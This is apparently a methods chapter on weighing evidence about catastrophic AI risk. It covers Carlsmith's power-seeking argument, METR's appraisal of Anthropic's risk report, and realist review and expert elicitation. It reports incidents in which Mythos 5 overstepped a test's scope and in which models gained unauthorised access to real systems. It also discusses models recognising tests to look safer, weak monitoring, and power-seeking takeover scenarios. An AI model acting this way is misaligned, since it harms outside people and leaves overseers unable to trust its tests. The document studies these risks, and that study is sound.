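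The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has already done much of the restating for loss of control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises that lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could gain by having power over people.

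Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows what the overall probability would be if that premise were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise | Probability | Main reason for doubt | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Progress in AI may be too slow | 7.9% |
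| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised tools that don't plan may do the work | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training may remove the tendency, or tests reveal it | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in all | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act first | 7.9% |
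| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain the damage | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future | 5.4% |

The total is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about. Fairly modest changes would be enough to explain the increase. For example, raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each brings the total to 10.4%.

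The conclusion follows from the premises, since nobody can consistently accept all six and deny that a catastrophe occurs. A second test is to delete premises and see whether the conclusion still follows. Here premises 4, 5 and 6 are enough. If deployed systems seek power, if the damage grows until humanity is permanently powerless, and if this is a catastrophe, then a catastrophe occurs whether or not anyone had strong incentives to build the systems. Premises 1 to 3 explain why premise 4 might come true. Restating the argument also shows that premise 5 is hard to check in practice, because nobody in 2070 could confirm that a loss of power was permanent.

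### Finding the premise that people disagree about

The total is the product of the probabilities given to the premises, so the ratio between two experts' totals is the product of their ratios at each premise. Suppose one expert gives premise 3 a probability of 80% and premise 5 a probability of 60%, while another gives them 20% and 40%, and they agree on the rest. Their totals are 15.4% and 2.6%, a sixfold difference. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 4 and premise 5 for a factor of 1.5, so a reviewer should record premise 3 as the main disagreement and look for further evidence about it.

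A single premise may still contain more than one question. Carlsmith is unsure both how hard it will be to build a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and how often a badly behaved system would look good enough to deploy. Such a system could pretend to be better behaved than it is, but he considers this a fairly specific behaviour, which developers will probably be watching for. Two people who both give the premise a 40% probability may have quite different worries, and a reviewer can find out only by splitting the premise.

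### Objections to multiplying premises

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised arguments that multiply the probabilities of a series of steps as the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so an author can make almost any outcome look unlikely by adding steps. If each step is given a 90% probability, the outcome has a probability of 53% with six steps and 28% with twelve, even if both versions describe the same events.

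People may also forget to assume the earlier premises when they estimate a later one. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 is for a world in which power-seeking systems are easier to build than safe ones, look attractive, and could bring large rewards. Without those conditions the premise looks doubtful, because companies have every reason to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster, so anyone who keeps picturing today's world will answer too low. Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier premises, so this is an objection to people's estimates.

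As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. He also reworded both versions so that each premise was a reason to expect things to go well. He admits these checks are weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. A better check would be to give the short and long versions to different people who have seen neither.

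Carlsmith also points out that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Someone who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many things have to happen first. That seems right, and it suggests using both methods and investigating any large gap between their estimates.

The objection that a catastrophe could happen by other routes is correct, and Carlsmith accepts it. Somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Suppose premise 3 is false, but in one such case out of ten, systems still seek power and do damage on the scale of premise 4. With the other numbers unchanged, this adds

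0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. Carlsmith would himself add a point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit his premises. His product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, though only if his six numbers are right. It leaves out other dangers altogether, such as people using AI to seize power.

One can also object to long arguments because a reader who has followed six plausible steps may not notice that the author argued for some of them much less than for others. Carlsmith acknowledges such gaps. His 65% for premise 1 comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on other research and isn't discussed in his report, and he says he hasn't thought very much about premise 6. A premise table with a column for evidence makes these gaps easy to see. Shortening the argument would make them harder to see, because the untested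 forecast would become part of a broader premise.

The numbers are also unstable. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He adds that the people he discusses these issues with most are heavily selected for worrying about them. A reviewer should record all of this, because "5%" on its own looks far more settled than he thinks it is.

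### Mapping linked disagreements

A single chain can't easily show several routes to the same outcome, or one uncertainty that affects several steps. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which published a summary report in 2022, drew a map instead. Its members started with Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI alignment, then read the literature and consulted experts. The map links each hypothesis, such as that AI capabilities will improve in sudden jumps, to the others it makes more or less likely. The project calls the most important points of disagreement "cruxes".

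The map starts with general beliefs about intelligence and the analogies people use for it. It continues with the technical paths to advanced AI, the speed of progress, and whether training produces systems with goals of their own, and ends with the ways humans might lose control. The project also covered how far safety research could help. Its members built the map in software so that users can enter their own probabilities.

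The speed of progress shows why this is useful. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give people some warning, which is one of his reasons for doubting premise 4, and he thinks people are more likely to contain the damage in premise 5 if AI improves gradually. Sudden progress would weaken both doubts at once. In the premise table it doesn't appear, but on a map it is one hypothesis with links to both outcomes. (How to handle such dependence numerically is a matter for a quantitative risk model.)

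Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic AI risk leaves disagreement implicit, in narrative discussion or in a set of alternative scenarios. A map requires people to state where they disagree. But it also needs many more judgments than a chain, and most of them are no better supported than Carlsmith's six. Reviewers could use a map to find the disagreements that matter most, then write a short premise table for each main route.

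### Adding new evidence to a premise

Carlsmith's premises are too broad for most experiments to test directly, and no experiment can test whether they will hold by 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches them to narrower claims, including the precondition that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test for this knowledge in the laboratory.

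Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 now looks low. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. But premise 1 doesn't require that, and 2070 is more than four decades away. Raising the premise to 95% brings the total to 7.5%. Even complete certainty would bring it only to 7.9%, so rapid progress in AI can't by itself settle the disagreement about the risk.

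Evidence on premise 3 is more important and harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, and the safeguards against hacking misuse that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

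A reviewer can count this finding both for and against premise 3. It supports the premise because a leading developer had trained a highly capable model that still overstepped its limits while pursuing a task. It counts against it by supporting one of Carlsmith's doubts, that ordinary testing would reveal many such problems in advance. The finding is less relevant to premise 4, because a model that exceeds its instructions to finish an exercise isn't necessarily seeking power, and the damage was far below a trillion dollars.

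The rate of 9 in 43 applies to one model on one kind of test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is not a reliable estimate of the true rate either, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system, and an earlier, smaller search missed one of the four cases.

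People also disagree about what the four cases show. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress the error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from this. Such an error can't explain what happened in the British test, where the connection was deliberate, so that test is the stronger evidence on premise 3, despite involving only 43 runs.

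Suppose a reviewer decides that the British result is twice as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false. The odds on the premise then double from 2:3 to 4:3, so its probability rises from 40% to 57%, and the total rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. The factor of two is still a judgment, but stating it lets other people dispute it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Developers also make arguments for safety, and outsiders have begun to appraise them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intend. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the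 harm from several other kinds of misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) appraised the case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

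A reviewer who records this as "independent evaluators agree that the risk is low" loses the most useful part of the appraisal. Limited capabilities are a reason to trust the models of July 2026, but the next model may not have the same limits. Good safeguards might have carried over to it. The reviewer should therefore record separate verdicts on the conclusion and on each reason, with the date after which each reason may no longer hold.

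Anthropic's claim about hidden misalignment also shows how a safety argument can count the same evidence twice. Four lines of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and tests of those models. Anthropic rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line separately, and as "very unlikely" overall. The lower overall rating makes sense if the lines could fail independently. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If earlier models did so too, the reassuring experience with them and the tests of the current models could mislead for the same reason.

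A safety case of this kind also needs the premise that its list of dangers is complete. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows how such a premise can fail. In an earlier report, Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated AI research, and METR objected that AI could speed up the research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before then. Omitting a danger also makes the estimated risk too low in Carlsmith's argument, which weakens his case, but the same omission makes a developer's case for safety look stronger.

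The record should also include the reviewers' terms of access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback, none of which altered their conclusions. METR had much more access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

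### What an argument can support

Reviewers most often use an argument in a synthesis to supply a mechanism, which shows them what to look for. For example, if AI lets one criminal run many attacks at once, a review of cyberattack losses has to cover the number of attacks per attacker as well as the number of attackers. Reviewers can include attacks per attacker even before anyone has measured it.

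An argument can also establish that a harm is possible. This takes only one coherent scenario that doesn't conflict with known facts. Such a scenario refutes any claim that the harm could never happen, but it doesn't show that the harm is likely. Reviewers should be wary when an author describes a scenario in great detail and then treats it as probable, since every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

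Some arguments give a bound on the probability of a disaster. If an AI system could cause a certain disaster only by working undetected for weeks, then the disaster is at most as likely as it is that a system with that ability exists. METR agreed with Anthropic for roughly this kind of reason. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound. Both kinds of bound depend on the accuracy of the probabilities used to calculate them, and an upper bound also fails if the disaster could happen in some other way.

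A theoretical argument can't establish a frequency by itself. Reasoning about incentives may convince everyone that AI will let gangs attack more targets, but it can't show whether they will make 10% more attacks or ten times as many. Someone has to count the attacks or elicit estimates from experts. Carlsmith's percentages don't follow from the logic of his argument, and he warns that his premises aren't precise enough for the kind of forecasting done on prediction markets. In a synthesis, his argument belongs with the mechanisms and his 5% with the elicited judgments, as one person's estimate from April 2021, alongside its range and the later increase.

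## Using realist synthesis for questions about safeguards

Arguments that AI is safe often rely on a premise about a safeguard. A developer might say that no dangerous model will reach the public because the company tests every model before release. Whether that is true depends on what people do with the test results, which may differ between companies. Realist synthesis suits such premises because reviewers use it to find out why a measure works in some circumstances and fails in others.

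The sociologist Ray Pawson first described the method in 2002, and Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2005), in *Realist review*, set out its steps for health policy. They start from a different view of causes than the one behind clinical trials. In a trial, researchers give people a treatment and see whether the outcome changes. Realist reviewers also look for the mechanism, which is the process that connects the measure to the outcome, and for the context that lets it operate. A training course may reduce unemployment because people learn skills that employers want, but the same course will do little in a town with no vacancies. Reviewers write such findings as context-mechanism-outcome statements:

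> Where employers have vacancies (context), the course reduces unemployment (outcome), because trainees learn skills that employers want (mechanism).

A policy has hardly any effect except through what people believe and choose. Trial researchers use placebos and blinding to keep people's beliefs from affecting the result, but a reviewer who excluded beliefs and choices from a policy review could not explain how the policy works.

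Realist reviews follow no fixed procedure, so readers depend on the reviewers to explain what they did. *RAMESES publication standards* (Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2013) lists 19 items that a report should contain. A panel of 37 specialists agreed on them over three rounds of an online survey. Among other things, reviewers have to describe and justify any changes to their original plan and explain how they decided which data to use.

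### Stating the theory

Pawson and colleagues examine the policy of publishing hospital ratings. In theory, officials measure performance and publish the results, then the public or the health service puts pressure on poor performers, which improve in response. Every stage can fail. The ratings may not account for how ill the patients were, newspapers may use them only to shame hospitals, the public may not care, and hospitals may dispute the figures or learn to game them. There are also rival explanations for the pressure, which could come from regulators, patients going elsewhere, institutions that buy care, or embarrassment.

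The theory behind testing AI models before release has a similar shape:

| Stage | How it should work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Testers discover that the model can do something dangerous | The tests are too easy, or the model recognises them and behaves better |
| Reporting | The result reaches the people who decide on release | It arrives late, or somebody softens it |
| Decision | They delay the model, restrict it or add safeguards | They release it on schedule and explain the result away |
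| Containment | The danger stays away from the public | Somebody steals the model, or a rival releases a similar one |

No review can cover all of this, so reviewers agree on a short list of theories with whoever commissioned the work. They might look for the weakest stage, compare the same measure in several settings, compare official expectations with practice, or decide between rival theories. The example here decides between rival theories and concentrates on the decision stage.

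According to the "warning" theory, testing works because decision-makers learn about a danger that they would face consequences for ignoring. The "paperwork" theory is that testing mainly produces a record to justify a release they have already decided on. Both could be true in different places, so the reviewer has to say where each should hold and what evidence would count against it.

| | Warning theory | Paperwork theory |
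|---|---|---|
| Context | Outsiders can demand the results, the company fixed its limits before testing, and the launch date can move | Results stay private, the company can revise its own limits, and a rival is about to launch |
| Outcome after a bad result | Delay, restriction or new safeguards | Release on schedule |
| Documents for it | Launch plans that changed soon after a dated test result | Limits that the company raised after seeing a result, or test reports that it finished after the launch |
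| Documents against it | Records of on-time releases after bad results, in spite of outside scrutiny | Records of costly delays at companies that nobody outside was watching |

A long list of models that passed their tests and went on sale fits both theories equally well. Bad test results would help to tell the theories apart, but a company has good reason not to publicise them.

### Searching in rounds

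Reviewers search four times. They first browse to learn what kinds of document exist. For release testing, these would include companies' safety frameworks, the reports they publish with new models, and the European and Californian rules. They then look for theories, so a critic's blog post or a transcript of a legislative hearing can be as useful as a study. Once they have a short list of theories, they search for evidence that tests them. When the synthesis is almost complete, they search again for anything that might change it.

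Reviewers will find little evidence on "shame" or "pressure to launch" by searching a database for those words. Pawson and colleagues cite a review along realist lines in which 52% of the empirical studies came from following up references and 35% from databases.

Reviewers can also use evidence from other fields, because they are studying a mechanism rather than a topic. Pawson and colleagues suggest using research on school league tables to understand hospital ratings. A reviewer studying whether AI models behave differently when tested could look at Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. The case gives the reviewer an idea of what investigators had to do to discover the problem, but it can't show how often AI models do anything similar.

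The search stops when new documents no longer add anything to the theory. In practice, Pawson and colleagues admit, time and money often decide.

### Judging relevance and rigour

Each piece of evidence must be relevant, meaning that it helps to build or test one of the theories, and rigorous, meaning that the method behind it is credible enough for that use. Wong and colleagues apply both criteria to individual pieces of data within a document, whereas reviewers using JBI's checklists judge the whole text. A company's report on a new model may contain scores from careful tests and also an unsupported assurance that managers would have delayed the launch if the scores had been worse. A reviewer can accept the scores as good evidence about measurement and still treat the assurance as poor evidence about how managers make decisions.

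For example, METR's June 2026 tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 proved too easy for the model. This is good evidence that measurement can fall short even when a capable outside tester does it, but it is irrelevant to the decision stage.

METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report is partly relevant to reporting. The public version left out examples of weak monitoring, so people who read only that version got a more reassuring picture. But monitoring a model in use isn't the same as testing it before release. The review also looked back at the risk as of July, so it can't show whether an outside warning would have stopped a launch.

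The British government's test, in which Mythos 5 overstepped its limits, is evidence that testing finds real problems. But the test also affected outsiders, so the testing itself did some harm. The table of stages has no place for such harm, and the reviewer should add one. Pawson and colleagues expanded their map in the same way, from four theories to seven, as they found rival accounts of how hospital ratings go wrong.

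None of these three cases helps decide between the warning theory and the paperwork theory, because none records what managers decided about a launch after a bad result. Reviewers should therefore look next for dated results and dated launch decisions, perhaps in court filings, answers to regulators or accounts by former staff.

### Refining the statements

The closest published evidence on the decision stage comes from government agencies that use AI. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) found that audits supported accountability and fairness where regulation and staff capacity were stronger. In a fragmented organisation, audits turned into symbolic compliance, which improved transparency towards outsiders but didn't make anyone accountable. Impact assessments brought gains while agencies were designing a system, but those gains eroded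 once the system was in use and staff put documentation ahead of action.

That pattern weakly supports the idea that both theories are true in different contexts. The contrast between audits rests on three studies, from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, and a municipal office under a national regulator is very different from an AI company racing a competitor.

Still, the review gives a reason to change the initial theory. Gagua and colleagues conclude that outside conditions such as clear regulation weren't enough unless the organisation had also built the measure into its roles and routines. The warning theory mentioned outside scrutiny and said nothing about who inside the company could act on a result. A refined pair of statements might read:

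> Where outsiders can demand the results and a named person can stop the launch (context), bad results lead to delays or restrictions (outcome), because that person would have to answer for ignoring them (mechanism).

> Where outsiders can demand the results but nobody inside the organization has the authority to stop the launch (context), bad results lead to longer reports but don't change the launch date (outcome), because staff can satisfy the outsiders with documents (mechanism).

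Reviewers could test these statements using California's law and the EU AI Office's enforcement powers, which both took effect in 2026. If scrutiny matters, bad results should lead to delays or restrictions more often after those changes than before. Reviewers would have to look at what follows each bad result instead of counting delays, because models have also become more capable and probably produce more bad results. If nothing changed at companies where no one had the authority to stop a launch, that would support the second statement.

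Realist reviewers end with conditional advice. In this case they might tell a regulator that if a company can't name the person able to stop a launch, its testing shouldn't count for much as a safeguard. Pawson and colleagues insist on such cautious wording, and they want the people who will use the advice involved from the beginning.

### What pooling would miss

Suppose ten companies test their models, and each has the same number of dangerous ones. At five companies testing prevents 60% of the dangerous releases, and at the other five it prevents none. The pooled estimate is that testing prevents 30%, which is wrong for all ten. A regulator who relied on it would trust half the companies too much and the other half too little.

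Statisticians can look for such differences by splitting the studies into groups, but they need enough studies and the right way to split them. For AI safeguards there may be only a few usable cases, each with a different kind of record. A realist reviewer can combine a test score, a leaked schedule and a change in the law because each bears on a different part of one explanation. Most questions about safeguards and policies suit this approach, because the measures work through people who can respond to them, evade them or stop caring about them.

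Realist synthesis can't produce the probability of a catastrophe, because reviewers pick cases that are informative rather than a representative sample. If a reviewer searches for launches that followed bad results and finds that six out of eight went ahead on time, the 75% depends as much on how the reviewer searched as on how the industry behaves. Pawson and colleagues say that realist review will never yield effect sizes that apply generally. For loss of control, the final outcome has also never occurred, so reviewers can study only the earlier stages.

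A realist review can still improve a probability from another source. If the two refined statements hold up, analysts should ask experts for two separate estimates of the chance that a bad result stops a launch, one for companies where a named person can stop the launch and one for companies where nobody can.

### Realist reviews of AI so far

Gagua and colleagues started with 1,301 documents and kept 21 studies, nine of them from Scandinavia. They also report that training helped staff in some agencies interpret an AI system's output, but led staff in others to rely on the system more and oversee it less. They searched for documents in March 2024, so the review includes no studies of the 2026 changes in California and the EU.

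The other reviews are about health. Mills, Mangone and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbots to Improve Sexual and Reproductive Health*, used 58 sources, 19 of them from outside that field. They found chatbots promising where people are embarrassed to talk to a person, and less useful for anyone without a private phone or computer. King, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 101 documents about AI for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Their analysis suggests that specialist centres would gain mainly from a lighter workload. One theory is that pathologists there already check difficult cases with each other. King and colleagues don't call their work a full realist review, because they only collected theories and left testing them to later interviews. Sharifi, Namvar and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare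 LLMs Go to Market*, assessed 23 news records about launches of healthcare language models, which are weak evidence of whether a product works.

None of these reviews concerns catastrophic risk, and Gagua and colleagues note that researchers have rarely used the method in AI governance. Anyone who applied it to release testing would have to adapt it with few examples to follow.

### Criticisms and replies

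The results depend heavily on the reviewer. Few of the studies that Gagua and colleagues read stated a mechanism, so the team often had to infer one, and sometimes they couldn't tell whether a passage described a mechanism or a context. The 2025 review *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation* acknowledges that its authors' worldview biased their interpretation. Pawson and colleagues concede that nobody can standardise or reproduce a realist review as they could a review of drug trials. They say reviewers should lay out their reasoning so that readers can see how each study led to each judgment. But Dada (2023) finds that many published realist reviews give minimal detail on how they selected and appraised their sources.

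An example that Wong and colleagues reprint with approval shows how much selection can matter. The reviewers, who were studying research done in partnership with communities, cut 7,167 citations to 594 papers and then to 200. They then added two more questions, partly to get a manageable number, which left 83. Later they dropped every project whose researchers didn't answer their request to check the list of papers. The reviewers reported all of this, as the standards require, so readers can see where another team might have chosen differently. Wong and colleagues accept that readers can't judge from such a description whether the individual decisions were right.

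The quality of realist reviews also varies widely. CEBM, the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, counted one realist review in an international register in 2011 and 46 in 2019, and warned that some published ones hardly seem to be realist reviews. Researchers have since published *A protocol to develop a Quality Assessment Tool for Realist Synthesis (QUATRES)*, and the tool may eventually help readers tell good reviews from bad. Hinds and Dickson argue on more philosophical grounds that current practice reduces complex problems to tidy theories and so departs from the critical realism it claims to rest on.

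For AI risk, the most serious problem is that a reviewer can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Mills and colleagues state that where conversations about sexual health cause stigma and embarrassment, people may turn to a chatbot because it is anonymous, but where such conversations are taboo, some people may avoid the chatbot because even an anonymous conversation carries stigma. Both statements are plausible and supported by studies, but together they fit any outcome unless somebody can say beforehand where the subject is merely embarrassing and where it is taboo. The refined statements about testing have the same weakness if a reviewer learns that a launch went ahead and only then decides that nobody "really" had the authority to stop it.

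The usual reply is that realist reviewers test rival theories against each other, so evidence for one can count against another. This works if the theories make different predictions and the reviewers wrote them down before seeing the evidence. But Pawson and colleagues advise against publishing a protocol that fixes the question and purpose in advance, because reviewers learn what to ask as they go. That advice seems wrong for a subject in which companies and their critics both have a stake in the answer. Reviewers could keep this flexibility and still save a dated copy of the theories, with explicit criteria for each context, before each round of searching. They should then test the final version on launches they didn't use to develop it.

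## Eliciting probabilities from experts

A realist review can't supply some probabilities, such as the chance that a bad test result stops a launch. If nobody has counted enough cases, analysts have to ask experts to estimate them.

Structured expert elicitation uses a protocol written beforehand to turn what experts know about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision Making*). It is more demanding than emailing a few people and averaging their replies, and it can be slow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the cybercrime project that divided uplift into four parts. A single risk model built with this method can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

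In *Expert opinion in decision-making*, Uttley, Falzon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that informal consultation may be enough for low-stakes, exploratory judgments. They recommend considering formal protocols when a high-stakes decision needs numbers. Soares and colleagues add that elicitation may be pointless if experts know too little to narrow the range of plausible answers, as with the infection rate of a new virus. The same may be true of some questions about loss of control, and analysts should be willing to report when it is.

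### Choosing the quantities

Experts should estimate facts, preferably ones that somebody could later look up, such as how many organisations the average ransomware gang will attack in 2031.

Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the problem. An expert who estimates the total effect of AI on losses has to consider criminals' motives, software flaws and ransom payments all at once. Dividing an attack into steps makes each estimate easier, but Murray and colleagues point out that it can make the total less accurate. An expert asked whether a gang will get into a network can draw on experience of every route that gangs use. If analysts ask only about particular routes, they may leave others out. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when there are data on how often attackers complete it but not on how they do so. They also don't ask how much AI improves a step that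 attackers complete more than 85% of the time without it, since the answer would hardly matter.

Researchers can ask experts for estimates that depend on what an AI model can do. In one method, they show experts a benchmark task and ask them to imagine a model that solves tasks up to that difficulty more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this model could develop a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, analysts can use its benchmark score to find an estimate without convening the panel again. However, the experts have to guess what else a model with that score could do, and two experts may imagine very different models.

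### Choosing the panel

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three abilities an expert needs: knowing the subject, applying that knowledge to new circumstances, and expressing it in numbers. Analysts usually select experts for their subject knowledge, but in many fields researchers have found no correlation between people's experience, education or reputation and the accuracy of their estimates.

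Hemming and colleagues tested a more open approach with questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They recruited 76 people with varying expertise, randomly assigned them to eight groups, and asked them to estimate 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as the catch of coral trout. A group's pooled estimate was almost always better than its members' individual estimates, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence for using a varied group instead of one eminent specialist, but it comes from a reef with long monitoring records, which don't exist for AI catastrophes.

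For the cyberattack question, a panel could include investigators who know the gangs, researchers who test AI models, and insurers who see the claims, since few people know both AI and crime well. Murray and colleagues also bring in superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning. For loss of control, people disagree about which expertise is relevant. Someone who trains AI models may know little about how governments would respond to an accident. If the analysts invite only people who accept the argument that advanced AI will seek power, their choice of panel will largely determine the answer.

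Experts also select themselves by choosing whether to take part in a survey. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts for the MIT-led study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks.

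Suppose half of the people invited to a survey are very worried about AI, and 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall response rate is 20%, and 75% of the respondents are very worried. Nobody knows whether this happened in the MIT-led study, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts. Analysts can check for this bias by sending one short question to a sample of the people who didn't reply.

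Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid among AI experts. Employees of AI companies have seen unreleased models, but their wealth may depend on the public's trust in those models. Researchers at safety organisations may depend on donors who think the danger is great. Excluding both groups would leave out much of the relevant knowledge. It seems better to record each person's interests and calculate the result with and without each group. In the MIT-led study, nine panellists (4% of those who named their type of employer) worked at frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, reviewed its design and employs two of the contributing authors. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

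### Briefing the experts

Before anyone gives an estimate, the analysts explain the purpose of the elicitation, define the terms and let the experts practise with probabilities. They also prepare a dossier of existing evidence, which is the main protection against availability bias, the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. For example, an expert who has just read about an AI-assisted attack on a hospital may overestimate how common such attacks are. A table of all recorded attacks makes this error less likely.

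But the dossier can cause anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and don't move far enough from it. Hemming and colleagues gave their participants past data only when the data were public and needed to clarify a question. Murray and colleagues gave theirs as much context as possible, including historical rates. The second approach seems better for cyberattacks, because experts who don't see the historical rate will start from a half-remembered one. The analysts can reduce anchoring by showing several years and sources instead of a single headline figure.

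Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of twelve probabilities for attacks without AI, along with the reasons given for those three, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three false ones. This shows that he read the material critically, but he was only one reviewer, and experts would find it harder to catch errors they share with the analysts.

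### IDEA's four-step question

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first study the question and answer it alone. For a quantity in the cyber example, the full question might be:

> A ransomware gang counts as active if it attacks at least one organisation in the United States during 2031. On average, how many US organisations will each active gang attack that year?
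>
> 1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number?
> 2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
> 3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
> 4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The order of the questions matters because experts who give a best guess first tend to anchor on it and add a little on either side. Asking for the lowest number first makes them think about why attacks might be rare, such as better defences or arrests. Asking for the highest number next makes them think about why attacks might be common.

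The fourth question is meant to reduce overconfidence. When people have to give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, the value usually falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. In IDEA, experts choose their own range and then state how confident they are that it contains the true value. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this format reduces overconfidence, though it doesn't remove it.

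Experts will give different levels of confidence, so the analysts convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose one expert answers 20, 120, 50 and 60%. To get an 80% range, the analysts multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60:

Lowest: 50 − (50 − 20) × 80/60 = 10

Highest: 50 + (120 − 50) × 80/60 ≈ 143

This adjustment is rough, so the experts should see the new range and be able to correct it. For a one-off event, such as an attack that shuts down the national grid before 2030, IDEA uses only the first three questions. The event will either happen or not, so nobody can check whether the range contained the "true" probability.

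A full answer to the cyberattack question also needs the same estimate for a world in which everyone has only the AI of 2026. The experts should give this second estimate right after the first, while they still remember their assumptions.

### Sharing reasons and asking again

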